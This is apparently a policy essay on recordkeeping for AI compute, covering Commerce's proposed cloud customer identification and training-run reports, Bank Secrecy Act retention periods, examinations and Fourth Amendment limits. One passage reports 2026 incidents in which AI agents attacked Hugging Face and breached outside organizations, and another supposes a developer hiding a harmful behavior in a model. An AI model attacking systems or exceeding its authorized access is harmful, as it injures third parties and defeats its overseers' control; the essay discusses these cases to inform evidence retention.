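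Much of the proposal's wording follows the bank rule. Each provider would need a written customer identification program (CIP) suited to its size and risks, and would have to form a reasonable belief that it knows each foreign customer's true identity. It could verify identity with documents or by other means. It would have to keep the identifying information, a copy or description of any document used, and a record of its verification methods, the results, and how it resolved any discrepancy.

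The list of customer details is different. A provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the locations from which it will use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and phone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

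Commerce's 2024 proposal would not require cloud providers to collect customers' national identification numbers or dates of birth. Commerce concluded from public comments that verifying the identification numbers would be too burdensome and was unnecessary. Leaving out both items makes the record easier to collect but makes it harder to tell apart two people with the same name.

The IP addresses that cloud providers would record under the Commerce proposal go well beyond what a bank collects under its customer identification program. They would form a running log of activity, whereas most of the other details describe the customer at one moment. An investigator could use the log to connect an account to an attack even if the customer had given a false name. But the log would also show when and roughly where honest customers worked, and a careful attacker could conceal their address with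 a proxy.

Commerce also used a 25% ownership test, but changed the other part of the bank rule. A bank records one person with significant responsibility for running a corporate customer, while a cloud provider would have to identify everyone who exercises "substantial control" over the customer. Commerce did not define that phrase and asked for comments on it. A broad reading could cover a foreign investor with a 20% stake and real power over the customer, and would make it harder for a provider to know when its list was complete.

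Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Banks must keep identifying details for five years after an account closes, but they must keep descriptions of the customer's documents for only five years after making the record. For an account opened in 2010 and closed in 2020, a cloud provider would therefore have to keep its description of the documents until 2022, seven years longer than a bank.

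| Question | Bank CIP record | Commerce customer record | Commerce training report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record? | The bank | The cloud provider or reseller | Commerce receives it from the provider |
| What does one record cover? | One customer | One foreign customer and its owners | One transaction that could lead to the training of a covered model |
| What triggers it? | Opening an account | Opening an account | Knowledge of the transaction |
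| What does it contain? | Identifying details and how the bank verified them | Identifying details, payment information, IP addresses and how the provider verified the identity | Customer details, estimated computation, dates, hardware and security practices |
| How long does the firm keep it? | Five years after closing, or five years after making the verification record | Two years after the customer closes or last uses the account | The proposal sets no period |
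| Who may read it? | Examiners, and investigators who use legal process | Investigators who make lawful requests; staff who need it | Commerce |

### Resellers and government checks

The proposal treats an American reseller as a provider, but lets it adopt the customer identification program (CIP) of the company that supplies it. An American provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if that reseller had a CIP that met the same standards. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would extend American rules abroad through contracts, but customers' names would not pass from company to company as they do under the Travel Rule. The reseller would keep its customers' details, and the American provider would normally see only the reseller's written procedures and an annual certification.

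Under the proposal, a provider would have ten calendar days after a request from Commerce to produce its own written customer identification program or a foreign reseller's. This deadline would not apply to files on individual customers. Those files are meant to help providers answer law enforcement requests. Commerce would have no general right to browse them, but it could conduct compliance assessments and request audits.

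Providers would also have to send Commerce an annual certification with far more information than an MSB's agent list. It would include the number of customers, a list of all foreign resellers, details of foreign customers whose identities the provider had not verified, and a description of how the provider detects cyberattacks and the training of large models. An MSB provides its agent list only on request, but Commerce would receive the reseller list automatically, so officials would know before an incident occurred which firms to question.

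Commerce also proposed special measures that would let it restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons or for customers in particular countries. These measures closely resemble a power the PATRIOT Act gave the Treasury against foreign banks and countries it finds to be a "primary money laundering concern". The Commerce text uses similar wording, referring to foreign persons of "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

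A provider could be exempt from the CIP requirements if Commerce approved its program for deterring abuse. The provider would watch for warning signs under such a program, and Commerce would count cooperation with investigators in its favor. The largest cloud providers already have big security teams, so they would probably get approval most easily. The firms most able to host a large training run might therefore not have to keep the standard identity records.

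### Reports on large training runs

The training reports are the part of the proposal most like a job record. A provider would file one when it knew, or had reason to know, that a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would contain the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and the type of accelerator. It would also describe how the customer protects the trained model from theft and list serious security breaches from the previous four years.

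If a foreign company made such a deal directly with an American provider on March 1, the provider would have until March 16 to report it to Commerce. If the deal went through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have until March 16 to tell the provider, and the provider would have until March 31 to tell Commerce. The provider could have to report a job before it began.

Commerce gave examples of who would have to report and when. An American company that invests in a foreign company by giving it cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the foreign company would use them to train a covered model. If an American company trained a model for a foreign client in someone else's data center, the company doing the training would report, not the data center's owner. A job could also become reportable after it started, if changes to the training or new findings about the model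 suggested that it would meet the definition.

The proposal left the computing threshold to later notices that Commerce could update. The 2023 order had set an interim test with two parts. The model had to require more than 10^26 operations, and the customer had to train it on a cluster in one data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The second part required about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed. Heim and colleagues' example of 60,000 chips running for 90 days would exceed 10^26 operations but not meet the second part. The H100 runs twice as fast at a lower numerical precision, and at that speed the same cluster would meet the second part, so a threshold based on speed has to state the precision.

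These reports would give officials advance notice but would be poor evidence of what happened later, because they contain estimates and the proposal does not require the provider to record the hours or computation the customer actually used. The provider would have to correct a report that was inaccurate when filed, but might not have to correct an honest forecast that turned out wrong.

### Domestic customers and ordinary jobs

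If a provider determined that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the proposal's identification rules would no longer apply to the account. Commerce asked whether it should also require providers to securely delete the information they had collected from such customers. The proposal would not require a lasting record of such a customer's identity or computing job, even if the customer rented the largest cluster in the country.

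The definition of a US person is also broad. It includes anyone located in the United States, so a foreign citizen working from an American office would count. It also includes companies organized under US law, although a foreign beneficial owner would bring such a company's account back under the rules. The provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check a claim to be American, but the ownership test has the same weakness as in banking, because a genuine American passport proves its holder's identity but not that the holder owns the company.

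Commerce had little choice but to exclude domestic customers. Both orders directed it to write rules about foreign persons and relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. The BSA has no such limit. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before a compute rule could cover Americans too.

Commerce largely chose to leave out records of computing jobs, since Executive Order 13984 let it decide which records providers should keep about foreign customers. The customer record would show who opened an account and when someone logged in, but not how many accelerators the customer used or for how long. Providers would usually have this usage data in their billing records, but the proposal did not require them to keep it or link it to the verified identity. The customer record might be enough to identify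 a suspect after a cyberattack, but it would not help much to determine whether a customer had secretly trained a large model.

### Comments, costs and status

Commerce received 21 comments when it sought public input in 2021, before it wrote the proposal. Many supported requirements to retain records, and commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. Some argued that skilled attackers would evade the checks. That objection is strongest for small servers, which an attacker can rent briefly with a stolen card. A false identity would be harder to maintain through months of payments for a large cluster.

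Most commenters expected substantial costs and wanted Commerce to weigh them against the benefits. Others warned that foreign customers might move to foreign clouds if Commerce imposed special measures. On privacy, many commenters focused on European and Californian data protection law. Some wanted assurance that providers could comply with those laws and the new rule. Others wanted investigators to regain access to information about domain name owners, which had become harder to obtain since the European law took effect.

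Commerce adopted several of the suggestions. It let providers design their own verification methods, excluded their foreign subsidiaries and created the exemption for abuse prevention programs. It also proposed that customer records be encrypted or similarly protected, and that only staff who needed them for their work could see them. These measures would protect customers from leaks and curious employees, but they do not answer the objection that opening an account should not require so much personal information.

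Commerce estimated that its proposal would cost between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure covers 25 providers and no domestic resellers. The high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce acknowledged that most probably do not resell cloud services. It could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers know it. It estimated that a training report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems too little for a form that covers a customer's security practices and four years of breaches.

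The comment period on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and it does not appear to have issued one since. The emergency powers law grants authority to the President, so Commerce needs an order delegating that authority to it. The revoked order was the basis for the training reports and for the duty to make foreign resellers run their own CIPs.

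Executive Order 13984 remained in force, so Commerce could still require providers to identify their foreign customers, including foreign resellers. It could perhaps extend this requirement to some of the resellers' customers, since the order also mentions people who sublease computing. But a final rule based only on that order would lack the only part of the proposal that recorded the size of a compute job. In November 2026, Commerce instead used its export control powers to issue a rule on remote access to AI chips.

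## The five-year retention rule

*Nature of records and retention period* (31 CFR 1010.430) requires financial institutions to keep all required BSA records for five years, so that payment and identity records still exist when an investigator asks for them. Institutions must also store each record so that they can retrieve it within a reasonable time, given its nature and age. The regulation doesn't specify a number of hours or days, so a bank can move older payment orders to slower, cheaper storage as long as it can still retrieve them.

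A bank can meet the requirement with records it makes in the ordinary course of business, and has to create a new record only where it would otherwise have none. If a compute rule copied this provision, a cloud provider could rely mostly on its billing records, but a developer with its own cluster would have to create job records to comply.

Temporary orders, such as the one FinCEN issued for two Minnesota counties, can set their own retention periods of up to five years.

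### When the five years begin

Section 1010.430 does not specify which event starts the five-year period. Other rules do for some records, and *BSA Record Retention Requirements* lists those rules for bank examiners. It is published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which bank supervisors agree on common standards. The table applies the rules to Ana, who sent $5,000 to Ben in the earlier example. Suppose she opened her account at Bank A on March 2, 2020, and closed it on April 30, 2026. In July 2026, Bank A decided that her transfer to Ben was suspicious and reported it.

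| Record | What starts the five years | Date in Ana's case | Bank A may delete it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of her driver's license and how the bank checked it | The bank makes the record | March 2, 2020 | March 2, 2025 |
| Payment order for the transfer to Ben | No stated event; presumably the transfer | June 10, 2022 | June 10, 2027, if no report relies on it |
| Currency transaction report on a $12,000 cash deposit | The bank files the report | September 15, 2023 | September 15, 2028 |
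| Name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number | The account closes | April 30, 2026 | April 30, 2031 |
| Suspicious activity report and supporting documents | The bank files the report | July 20, 2026 | July 20, 2031 |

The last retention deadline in Ana's file is July 20, 2031, more than five years after she stopped being a customer. Bank A must also keep the payment order until then, because it supports the suspicious activity report. Without the report, Bank A could have deleted the order four years earlier.

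These are the earliest dates on which Bank A may delete the records. The retention rule does not require it to delete anything, and a Treasury order or a criminal investigation can require it to keep particular records for longer. Under a neighboring rule in the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, people with foreign bank accounts must keep their own records of those accounts for five years, not counting any time during which they face criminal charges over their tax returns.

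Ana's identity records follow two retention schedules because banks objected to the original plan. The Treasury and the bank supervisors first proposed that banks keep all identity records, including copies of documents, until five years after an account closed. Credit card companies replied that their accounts have no fixed term, so they would have to keep the copies forever or remove them by hand. Some banks suggested one to three years after closing, and many preferred two years from the day the bank obtained the information, which would have matched the rule for credit applications. Others warned that copied documents would be hard to protect and could help identity thieves.

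In the final rule, the U.S. Treasury and the supervisors let banks keep a description of each document instead of a copy. They also saw little value in keeping verification records for five years after an account closed, because the information would probably be out of date by then. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* still has separate retention rules for verification records and customers' identifying information. It treats a credit card account as closed once it becomes dormant, which partly addresses the card companies' complaint.

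### Why five years

The Treasury, rather than Congress, chose the five-year period. The U.S. Code lets the Treasury Secretary set a period for each type of record that insured banks must keep, but the period cannot exceed six years unless the Secretary determines that a particular type of record needs longer. To require ten years for all of these records, the Treasury would have to justify the longer period for each type.

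Neither this statute nor section 1010.430 explains why the period is five years. The most likely reason is the deadline for criminal charges. Under the U.S. Code's *Offenses not capital*, prosecutors generally have five years from the date of a federal crime to bring charges, unless another law gives them longer. Records kept for only two years would often be gone while a prosecution was still possible.

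The retention period and the deadline for bringing charges match only roughly. Prosecutors have ten years to charge mail or wire fraud that affects a financial institution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses—Statute of Limitations*, an archived manual for prosecutors. The deadline may also be suspended, for example while a suspect is a fugitive, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statute of Limitation in Federal Criminal Cases* explains. The bank's retention period keeps running during that time unless someone has asked the bank to keep the records.

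Old records can also help prove a recent crime. According to the Justice Department manual, prosecutors can charge a fraud that began before the limitation period if the mailing they rely on falls within it. They might need the record of a seven-year-old payment to show how the scheme started, but the bank could have deleted it two years earlier.

The BSA's own civil penalties have a longer deadline. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* gives the Treasury six years from a transaction to impose a penalty, then two years to sue for the money, counted from the penalty or from the final judgment in a related criminal case, whichever is later. If Bank A had broken a rule when it handled Ana's transfer, the Treasury could penalize it until June 2028 and sue until June 2030, but the bank could ordinarily discard the payment order in June 2027. Congress added these deadlines in 1986, and a six-year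 retention period would have matched the first without exceeding the statutory limit.

Five years is therefore a reasonable compromise, but there is nothing special about the number. It covers the ordinary deadline for prosecution but not many of the exceptions. Investigators also need time to use a record, so one first requested near the end of the fifth year may arrive too late.

### Ten years for sanctions records

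The Treasury has linked retention to a legal deadline much more explicitly in its sanctions rules. In April 2024, Congress extended the time limit for bringing civil and criminal cases under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older sanctions law, from five years to ten. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, then doubled its retention period to match. OFAC published an interim rule in September 2024 that took effect the following March, and *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) made the change permanent.

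OFAC received only three relevant comments. One broadly supported the change and asked for more guidance on whom it covered. Another asked for a delay so that firms could add storage and staff. OFAC refused to delay the rule because firms had known about the new law since April 2024 and already had six months to prepare for the rule.

The remaining comment raised a harder problem. A European Union directive on money laundering requires financial firms to delete transaction records five years after their relationship with a regular customer ends, or five years after an occasional customer's transaction, so a bank subject to both laws might be unable to obey both. OFAC acknowledged the tension but made no exception, saying that its enforcement guidelines already let it consider conflicts between laws when it assesses an apparent violation. A bank can therefore cite the conflict in its defense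 after the fact, but it has no advance permission to depart from OFAC's rule.

The change did not affect the BSA's five-year rule. A bank must now keep records of transactions that fall under the sanctions rules for ten years, compared with five for records of ordinary payments. Banks that cannot easily separate the two may decide to keep both for ten years.

The ten-year rule already binds a compute operator whose business with a customer falls under sanctions, because it applies to "every person" who engages in a covered transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement for Economic Sanctions Compliance to 10 Years*. Commerce also based its 2024 proposal for cloud providers on the emergency powers law whose deadline Congress extended. Congress acted five days before the comment period on that proposal closed.

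The proposal would have let a provider delete a customer's identity records two years after the customer closed or last used the account. If a foreign customer last used an account on June 1, 2027, the provider could delete the records in June 2029, but the government could bring a case over that day's activity until June 2037. Two years would have been too short even under the old five-year deadline for bringing a case, and it looks much too short now that the deadline is ten years. Export controls have their own retention period, but it would not cover rentals outside those controls.

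Officials who are unsure how long they need firms to keep records have some reason to start with a long retention period. They can shorten it later, but lengthening a short one would not recover records firms have already deleted.

### How long incidents take to discover

A legal deadline shows how long the government might be able to use a record, but not how long people usually take to realize they need it. Three AI incidents disclosed in 2026 give some idea of that delay.

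- OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.
- An incident in June involving an OpenAI agent and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, came to light in August.
- Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests, which dated back to April.

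The delays range from about a week to about four months, though the longest may be too high because Anthropic could have discovered the breaches some time before it disclosed them. A company that deleted its detailed logs after 30 days would probably still have had what it needed for the Hugging Face attack, but it could have lost the evidence for the other two. Five years would have been ample in every case.

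But three incidents are a very small sample, and all of them involve AI developers' logs of their own agents. They show little about how quickly a cloud provider would discover that an outside customer had misused its chips. A developer can read its own agents' instructions and outputs, which a cloud provider normally cannot do with a customer's. The sample is also biased toward quick discoveries, because it includes only incidents that both happened and came to light in 2026. If some incidents from that year take three years to discover, nobody will know about them until 2029.

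Some harms may also happen long after the computing ends. Suppose a customer trains a model in 2027, someone steals a copy, and criminals use it in a cyberattack in 2034. Investigators may want to know who trained the model, how much computation went into it and whether the same customer trained others, but a job record kept for five years would have expired in 2032. Records could also expire before investigators need them if a developer hid a harmful behavior in a model and nobody triggered it for years.

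It is hard to say how often this will matter. AI models have improved so quickly that criminals in 2034 may have little use for one from 2027, and the stolen copy might itself contain clues about where it came from. Still, the possibility is a good reason to keep short summaries of large training runs for longer than the 2026 incidents alone would justify, if keeping them is cheap.

### How much storage the records need

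Job records take up very little space. Telemetry takes up much more, although less than one might expect. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators and takes 20 readings from each every ten seconds, such as temperature, power draw and how busy the chip is. If each reading takes up 8 bytes, one round of readings needs

100,000 × 20 × 8 bytes = 16 megabytes.

A day has 8,640 ten-second intervals, so the operator collects about 138 gigabytes a day, or about 252 terabytes over five years before compression. The table compares this with other choices. The last row is based on an assumed 10,000 jobs a day and 2 kilobytes per job record, or about a page of plain text.

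| What the operator keeps | One day | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readings per accelerator every ten seconds | 138 gigabytes | 252 terabytes |
| The same readings every second | 1.4 terabytes | 2,500 terabytes |
| Hourly averages of the readings | 384 megabytes | 0.7 terabytes |
| Job records | 20 megabytes | 37 gigabytes |

For a company with 100,000 accelerators, five years of job records would fit on an ordinary laptop. The ten-second telemetry needs nearly 7,000 times as much space, but the company could still afford to store it. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and an accelerator rents for $2 an hour, storing five years of readings costs about as much each month as renting three or four accelerators.

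The calculation leaves out time stamps, labels and backup copies, which could multiply the total several times. It also leaves out detailed records of network traffic, which could be far larger. The total rises in proportion to the number of readings and how often the operator takes them, so a rule requiring operators to keep "all telemetry" could become very expensive. It could also encourage them to collect less. A rule would have to specify which readings operators must keep and how often they must take them.

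### Separate periods for summaries and telemetry

The identification rule for banks already requires them to keep some information longer than the evidence behind it. A compute rule could similarly require operators to keep a job record for many years and the telemetry behind it for a much shorter time. This would make sense because telemetry is bulky and sensitive, and a good job record preserves its most important results. The Treasury's argument about stale information would not support it. A description of a driver's license becomes less useful when the license expires or its holder moves, but a power reading from 2027 will be just as accurate in 2035.

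If officials based the rule on the emergency powers law, it would be sensible to require operators to keep job records for ten years, which would match the deadline for bringing a case. The choice would be closer under a new law with the ordinary five-year deadline, because ten years would still help with delayed harms but five would give customers more privacy. A rule could require ten years for the largest training runs and five for everything else.

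A provider should keep a customer's identifying information until the last of that customer's job records expires. If a customer trains a model from March to May 2027 and closes its account on June 1, the provider could delete the customer's identity in June 2029 under the two-year period in the Commerce proposal. The job record might survive until 2037, but an investigator who found it would see only an account number and no name.

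A rule could require operators to keep telemetry for one year. That is about three times the longest delay in the 2026 incidents, although those incidents are too few to show that one year is enough. The year should start when the job ends. If it started separately for each reading, an operator could delete the first readings from a nine-month training run only three months after the run finished. Bank payments do not raise this problem because each has a single date.

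Before deleting the readings, the operator should use them to calculate the chips' average utilization and add it to the job record. Without that average, anyone who later wanted to know the amount of computation would have to guess. An investigator who distrusted the average after the first year would still have no way to check it. This is a particular concern with developers that run their own clusters, because they would be calculating the figures for their own jobs. Hourly averages would provide a partial check and take up only 1.4 terabytes over ten years. They would show how heavily the chips were used and for how long, but not the second-by-second patterns that might help distinguish training from other work.

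### The case for deletion

The strongest reason for an operator to delete telemetry, even though storage is cheap and keeping everything avoids deciding what to delete, is that a leak could harm customers. Detailed readings can show when a company trains its models, how large the training runs are and perhaps how it organizes them. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from several years of this data. Encryption and limits on staff access reduce the risk, but they sometimes fail, and a thief cannot steal readings the operator has already deleted. Commenters on the proposed identification rule for banks made much the same point about copies of identity documents.

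Deletion also limits how officials and others can use the data later. Once an archive exists, a company in a commercial dispute could ask a court for its rival's records, or a later government could find a new use for them.

The BSA offers little help here because it sets a minimum retention period but no maximum. A compute rule could limit how long operators keep telemetry, with an exception when an investigator asks them to preserve data from a particular job. Customers should also be able to request preservation, because detailed readings could clear a customer wrongly accused of training a prohibited model.

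A maximum would also reduce conflicts with European privacy law. The directive that concerned OFAC's commenter covers financial firms, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits how long other companies may keep personal data. Most of a job record concerns a company and its hardware, so keeping it for ten years should raise fewer objections. The log of IP addresses and access times in the Commerce proposal is much more personal, but an operator could delete it after a year or two and still keep the company's name and the size of its training run.

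## Who may inspect the records

Examiners read bank records to check the bank, while investigators read them to pursue a suspect. An examiner might open the order for Ana's $5,000 transfer to check that Bank A recorded her address. An investigator might open the same order to find out whom she paid.

The BSA's own rules let examiners inspect records only to check compliance, so an investigator has to rely on some other law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart J—Miscellaneous* (2022) sets this limit and makes narrow exceptions, such as for a bank's list of customers who never supplied a taxpayer number.

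The Treasury has more freedom with the reports it receives. It can share them with any federal, state, local or foreign agency whose head explains in writing what information the agency needs and why. Congress and the intelligence agencies can get them on similar terms, but the public can't get them through a freedom of information request. The Treasury can therefore pass on a report of Ana's $12,000 cash deposit without contacting Bank A, while her payment order stays at the bank until someone uses legal process to get it.

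### Who examines the firms

FinCEN leaves most BSA examinations to other agencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.810* mostly assigns them to whichever agency already supervises a firm. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines national banks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission examines securities brokers. The section still lists the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989.

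The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines most of the financial firms that have no federal bank supervisor, including MSBs. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), part of its staff manual, this authority covers only examination, and FinCEN decides nearly all civil penalties. Bank regulators depend less on FinCEN because they can also impose penalties under their general enforcement statutes, as the FFIEC notes.

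The IRS also investigates most criminal violations of the BSA rules, so it employs both examiners and investigators. In *United States v. Deak-Perera* (1983), a federal court held that examiners can't use a BSA examination as cover for a tax examination. Examiners can still refer cases to other parts of the agency, and the IRS counts how many go to its criminal investigators. The ruling therefore limits why an examiner may open a file, but it protects customers less after that.

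### An examination from start to finish

Federal law generally requires a full examination of each insured bank every 12 to 18 months, and supervisors normally check BSA compliance during that examination. Suppose examiners want to check Bank A's funds-transfer records.

1. They read the bank's assessment of its own risks, its internal audits and the previous examination report to decide where problems are most likely.
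2. They send the bank a request list before they visit. It might ask for written procedures, staff training records and a list of the past year's transfers of $3,000 or more.
3. They choose a sample from that list, perhaps 100 transfers, and include more of the riskier ones.
4. They test the sample. If it includes Ana's transfer, they check that the payment order has her name, address and account number, ask an employee to find it by her name, and confirm that Bank A sent the required details to Bank B.
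5. They discuss any errors with the bank's managers and decide whether each was an isolated mistake or part of a wider problem. They then write a report of what the bank must fix, and the next examination team checks that it did.

Examiners have to draw their sample of payments from the bank's payment system. If they drew it from the file of retained payment orders, they would not find missing orders. An examiner of compute operators should likewise start with the machines' schedules or electricity use and then look for the matching job records.

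Random sampling works well for catching careless recordkeeping. If 2% of an operator's job records are missing, a sample of 100 jobs has an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). But if an operator has hidden one job among 10,000, the same sample has only a 1% chance of including it. Examiners should therefore check every job above a high size threshold, which would be practical because very large jobs are rare, and sample the rest.

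Regular examinations don't guarantee compliance even at banks, since TD Bank pleaded guilty to BSA crimes in 2024 despite years of federal supervision.

### Deadlines and refusals

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, a bank has 120 hours to answer a federal bank regulator's request for information about compliance with money laundering rules. The request can concern the bank or one of its customers, and it can cover documents for any account the bank manages in the United States. The 120 hours include nights and weekends, so a bank that receives a request at 4 p.m. on Friday has until 4 p.m. on Wednesday.

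The BSA's retention rule requires only that a bank be able to retrieve records within a reasonable time, so the 120-hour rule sets the firm limit on how long retrieval can take. The 120-hour rule applies to credit unions and securities brokers as well as banks, but not to money services businesses, and only bank regulators can use it. A compute operator could easily produce job records within 120 hours because the files are small, but it might need longer to retrieve telemetry from an archive.

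If a firm refuses to cooperate, the Treasury can issue a summons, but only for civil enforcement of the BSA and with a senior official's approval. If the firm still refuses, the Treasury refers the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to order compliance. A firm that disobeys the court can be punished for contempt. The firm pays the cost of producing the records.

The maximum civil penalty for a recordkeeping violation involving a funds transfer has been $26,262 since January 2025, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. That amount would be too low for a compute rule. A customer who rents 1,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each pays $48,000 a day, so an operator that deliberately kept no record of the job would risk less than one day's revenue from it. A daily penalty, or one based on the size of the job, would be a stronger deterrent.

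### FinCEN's 2026 proposal on examinations

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would narrow what examiners can criticize in the compliance programs of banks, MSBs and several other kinds of financial firm. According to the National Law Review, the rule would separate faults in a program's design from faults in how staff carry it out. A program would count as effective if it had the standard elements, such as internal controls, training and independent testing, and the firm implemented it "in all material respects". FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect every illicit transaction.

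According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analysis, FinCEN also wants to stop examiners from substituting their own judgment for a firm's reasonable assessment of its risks. A firm could then openly give less attention to lower-risk customers.

Under a proposed FinCEN rule described in the National Law Review and Mondaq, federal bank regulators would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice before taking significant action over a bank's anti-money-laundering program. The notice would include the relevant parts of the draft report and the examiners' working papers. This could help agencies apply the rules more consistently, but it would delay urgent cases by a month and could let a lenient FinCEN discourage a stricter regulator. The requirement would not bind examiners until FinCEN issues a final rule.

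A compute rule could use the same distinction between design and operation. It would be a design fault if nothing linked an operator's billing and scheduling systems, and an operating fault if the link worked but staff forgot to record 3 of 200 jobs. The design fault calls for quicker action because it affects every record.

Deference to the firm makes less sense for records than for decisions about risk. Competent operators could disagree about whether a customer looks suspicious, but they should agree on whether a file includes the chip type and hours of use.

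### How investigators obtain records

An investigator can get Ana's payment order in several ways. A federal prosecutor can use a grand jury subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's advance approval, although the bank can ask a court to cancel it. Some agencies can issue their own subpoenas or summonses when a statute allows it. A judge can issue a search warrant only after finding probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime.

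These methods work only if the investigator knows which bank to ask. If not, section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows law enforcement to ask many institutions at once. A law enforcement agency gives FinCEN a suspect's name and certifies that it is investigating terrorism or significant money laundering. FinCEN sends the name to thousands of institutions. Each one searches for accounts held in the past 12 months and certain transactions from the past six months, and has two weeks to report a match. The agency learns only that a match exists, so it must use a subpoena or another legal process to get the documents.

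| Who wants the record? | For what purpose? | What do they use? | Does a judge approve it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiner | To check the bank's compliance | A request, with 120 hours to answer | No |
| IRS examiner at an MSB | To check the MSB's compliance | A request, or a summons if the MSB refuses | No, but only a court can enforce the summons |
| Federal prosecutor | To investigate a crime | A grand jury subpoena | No, but the bank can challenge it |
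| Police officer or federal agent | To investigate a crime | A search warrant | Yes |
| Agency that doesn't know which bank to ask | To find institutions that have dealt with a suspect | A section 314(a) request through FinCEN | No |

A version of section 314(a) would help when a developer divides a training project among cloud providers to stay below a threshold. Suppose officials send the developer's name to 25 operators and three report a match. The officials can then subpoena those three operators' job records and add up the computation. A compute search should go back further than the bank version, because a developer could spread a project over more than a year. It should also require serious suspicion, or officials could use it to monitor ordinary customers.

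The U.S. Code gives the government further power over foreign banks that hold accounts at American banks. The Treasury or the Attorney General can subpoena records related to such an account, including records kept abroad, and a conflict with foreign secrecy law doesn't by itself excuse the foreign bank. If the foreign bank neither complies nor wins a court challenge, either one can make the American bank end the relationship within 10 business days.

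Congress could create a similar power over foreign resellers of computing. If a reseller refused to identify a customer, the government could order the reseller's American supplier to stop serving it. This would be stronger than relying on a contract that the supplier might be reluctant to enforce. But identifying the customer could breach the privacy law of the reseller's own country, so the power would be best reserved for large computing jobs.

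### The cases on bank and hotel records

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. When an official demands a compute record, the customer might object because the record describes the customer's activities, and the operator might object because it owns the record. The Supreme Court has treated these two kinds of objection differently.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court held that requiring banks to keep records is not itself a search. It also upheld the requirement to report large cash transactions. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise harder questions, since financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs. The case suggests that Congress could require compute operators to keep job records, but that requiring them to send every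 record to the government would be legally riskier.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), prosecutors had obtained checks and deposit slips from the banks of a man charged with running an illegal whiskey business. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. As Justice Elena Kagan recounted in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court reasoned that he had given the information to the bank voluntarily, that its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and that he took the risk that the bank would pass it on. By this reasoning, a developer would have little constitutional protection for the name, hardware and hours in an operator's billing records.

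Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally use a subpoena, a warrant or another listed procedure, notify the customer and allow time for a court challenge. A court can delay the notice if it would endanger an investigation. The Act has large exceptions for grand jury subpoenas and bank examinations, and state and local police don't have to follow it.

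The 1978 Act also protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people. If Congress copied that definition for computing, the law would protect a student who rents a few chips but almost none of the companies that train large models. Those companies have trade secrets to protect, so a compute law should probably give them notice too, but allow delays when notice might lead a suspect to destroy evidence.

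The operator has stronger rights under *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. Owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court left the duty to keep records in place but struck down the inspection provision, 5–4, because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision maker review the demand before they faced punishment.

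The rules are looser for what the Court calls closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it listed only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Cloud computing has much less history of close regulation than any of them. A compute rule should therefore let an operator challenge a demand before facing a penalty. The BSA summons is a good model because a firm can refuse it and make its case in court. A 120-hour deadline would need a similar safeguard, perhaps a pause while an administrative judge considers an objection.

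### Phone location data and *Chatrie*

The Court limited the reasoning of *Miller* in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained at least seven days of a suspect's location data from cell phone companies. The Court held that obtaining the data was a search, because it gave a detailed picture of his life and people who carry a phone can hardly avoid producing it. Officials generally need a warrant for such data.

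*Chatrie* extended this protection in June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to provide data about phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first provided data without names for 19 phones. It then gave police more data on nine and the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

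Six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. It also rejected the claim that users had voluntarily shared their movements by turning on Google's location service, because people have to turn on some service for nearly everything they do on a phone. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

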